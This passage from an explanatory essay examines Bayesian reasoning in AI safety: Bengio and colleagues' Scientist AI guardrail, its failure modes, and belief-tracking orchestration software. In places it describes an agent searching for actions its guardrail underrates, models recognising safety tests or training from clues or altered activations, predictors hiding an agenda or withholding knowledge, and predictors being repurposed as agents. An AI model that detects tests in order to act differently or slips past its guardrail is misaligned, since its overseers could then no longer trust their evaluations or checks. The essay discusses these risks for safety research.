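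The theorem is simple algebra, so its usefulness depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot causes serious harm only if its guardrail wrongly approves 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Real errors would not be independent, because a single misconception, such as the belief that flattery is harmless, could cause thousands of wrong approvals. Researchers can't calculate C or R directly, and the tests that the paper proposes could refute a small value of R but not confirm it.

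The 2026 paper does not report a trained Scientist AI, and it gives only a list of requirements for labelling text. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) reasonably calls the approach an architectural bet.

### Correct updates from wrong assumptions

A coherent reasoner with a bad prior or bad likelihoods can become confidently wrong. Suppose a guardrail assigns harmless and hostile agents the same probability of copying a password file. Even if it applies Bayes' rule exactly, seeing an agent copy many such files will never raise its estimate that the agent is hostile. In experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Murphy, learned shortcuts or direct judgement sometimes beat exact updating for this kind of reason.

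In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues reply that a Bayesian model is still safer than a network that settles on one explanation. If two theories fit the data equally well and only one predicts harm, ordinary training may lead a network to either, whereas a Bayesian model gives weight to both. They also propose that the guardrail reject any action that is harmful under any sufficiently plausible reading of its safety rules.

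This is a good reply if the system's theories include the right one, but it doesn't help if they all share the same mistake. The 2026 argument leaves that problem open because it measures danger by the ideal posterior rather than by what would actually happen. It also assumes that a guardrail using the ideal posterior would be safe enough. Bengio and colleagues say it is a separate question whether the data allow the posterior to identify the relevant dangers.

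### Too many explanations to check

Exact Bayesian inference is impossible for most real questions. Estimating how likely grass is to be wet after rain is easy, but estimating how likely it is to have rained, given that the grass is wet, requires considering every other possible cause. With 30 unknown yes-no facts, there are already about a billion combinations to consider.

In their Scientist AI proposal, Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to approximate the Bayesian posterior. They argue that the training objective has a single best solution, the correct posterior, so more computing power should make the system both more accurate and safer. They contrast this with reward-trained agents, which may find more ways to cheat as they become more capable. Until the approximation is good enough, they would use cautious thresholds and let the system decline to answer.

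Caution helps with errors the system can detect, but an approximate posterior may miss an explanation entirely, which is a more serious problem. The 2025 paper compares the search for explanations to finding every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, and concedes that nobody could be sure they had found them all. It suggests including every theory scientists have already proposed, but this would not cover a new kind of danger. When the paper appeared, researchers had tried these methods only on small theories in narrow subjects.

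An agent could also search for actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates. Bengio and colleagues would require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. That may be hard if companies keep putting most of their effort into agents.

### Predicting agents without becoming one

Predicting people means predicting their plans and deceptions, so a good predictor must be able to model agents. Bengio and colleagues argue that modelling an agent doesn't require having its goals. They think dangerous agency needs intelligence, goals and the means to act, and they would remove the goals and restrict the means. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical blog post, objects that enough intelligence can lead to both goals and the means to act.

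Someone could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal and then carrying out the answer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using a second copy of the system to block dangerous questions and answers.

Even a predictor without goals can influence events. If it publicly gives a bank a 95% chance of failing, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast come true, while a forecast of 5% might have been just as accurate. The 2025 proposal is to ask for predictions as if nobody would see them. In the 2026 version, the system models the effect of publishing each forecast, and separate code that people can inspect chooses among the forecasts that would prove accurate. Someone still has to decide what rule that code uses to choose.

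The posterior could also favour a theory with a hidden agenda. Bengio and colleagues answer that an agenda makes a theory longer, and that each extra bit of length halves its prior, so ten extra bits would divide it by 1,024. That penalty is a fairly weak defence by itself, since about seven heads in a row favour coin A over coin B by the same factor. Bengio and colleagues add that a real agenda would take many more than ten bits, and that a theory with one would usually predict the data less well.

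The network might also have beliefs that it can't express in language. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that such a system might withhold knowledge but would not lie. A guardrail that withheld knowledge about the action under review could still be dangerous.

### Better reasoning for bad ends

Imran and colleagues warned that better updating would also make a misaligned agent more capable and harder to test. Suppose an agent gives a 10% chance to being in a safety test, then notices three independent clues, each three times as likely in a test as in ordinary use. A Bayesian would raise the probability to 75%. One of the more Bayesian base models that Imran and colleagues studied moved only about half as far as it should have, in log-odds. An agent that under-reacted as much would reach only 35%, so correcting this fault could make it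 much better at recognizing tests. Learning to infer which flight a user wants may also make an assistant better at inferring what the user wants to hear.

Models may already notice unusual clues, such as changes to their own activations. In a study listed by LawZero, researchers altered models' activations during one sentence of a prompt, and models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily identify which sentence it was. Some training methods alter activations in a similar way, so the researchers discuss whether a model could learn to recognize that it is in training.

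Bayesian teaching improves the reasoning of the same model that acts, so its effect on safety depends on that model's aims. Scientist AI avoids this by giving the better reasoning to a predictor that is used to check the agent. But an accurate predictor would help someone planning a crime, and Bengio and colleagues say that laws and international agreements would have to address misuse. The 2026 safety argument covers neither misuse nor agents built around the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the organization is now working on such agents.

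### Keeping beliefs outside the model

A less ambitious option is to keep an agent's important beliefs in ordinary software. Papamarkou and colleagues argued in a 2026 position paper that the software orchestrating AI agents, which decides which models and tools to use, should be "Bayes-consistent". The language model would read documents and estimate likelihoods, while a program stored and updated the probabilities.

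An agent that pays invoices might start with a 2% probability that a supplier's email account has been hacked. An email from that account then gives new bank details, which the model judges 20 times as likely if the account has been hacked. A program raises the probability to 29% and, under a company rule, asks a person to approve the payment. A week later, in a new chat, the agent receives an unusual request for secrecy, which is three times as likely if the account has been hacked. The program starts from 29% and reaches 55%. A model with no record of the first email would start again from 2% and reach 6%.

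Software of this kind would prevent some of the failures described earlier. It would carry beliefs from one chat to the next, do the arithmetic right and give the same answer however the question was worded. An auditor could read the stored probability, see which evidence changed it and check whether the agent acted on it. The flight experiment gives some indirect support, since the program that chose flights from the oracle-taught model's beliefs did better than the model itself. But Tsvilodub and colleagues had to extract those beliefs with probes, which they could fit only because they knew the correct answers.

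The program would still depend on the model's likelihoods. If the new bank details and the request for secrecy shared an innocent cause, such as a confidential merger, treating them as independent evidence would exaggerate the risk. Software could therefore store the model's overall judgement and its reasons, as Murphy's forecasting agent did, and use exact updating only where someone has measured the likelihoods. The model could also act on a belief other than the stored one, so an auditor would still have to check its actions.
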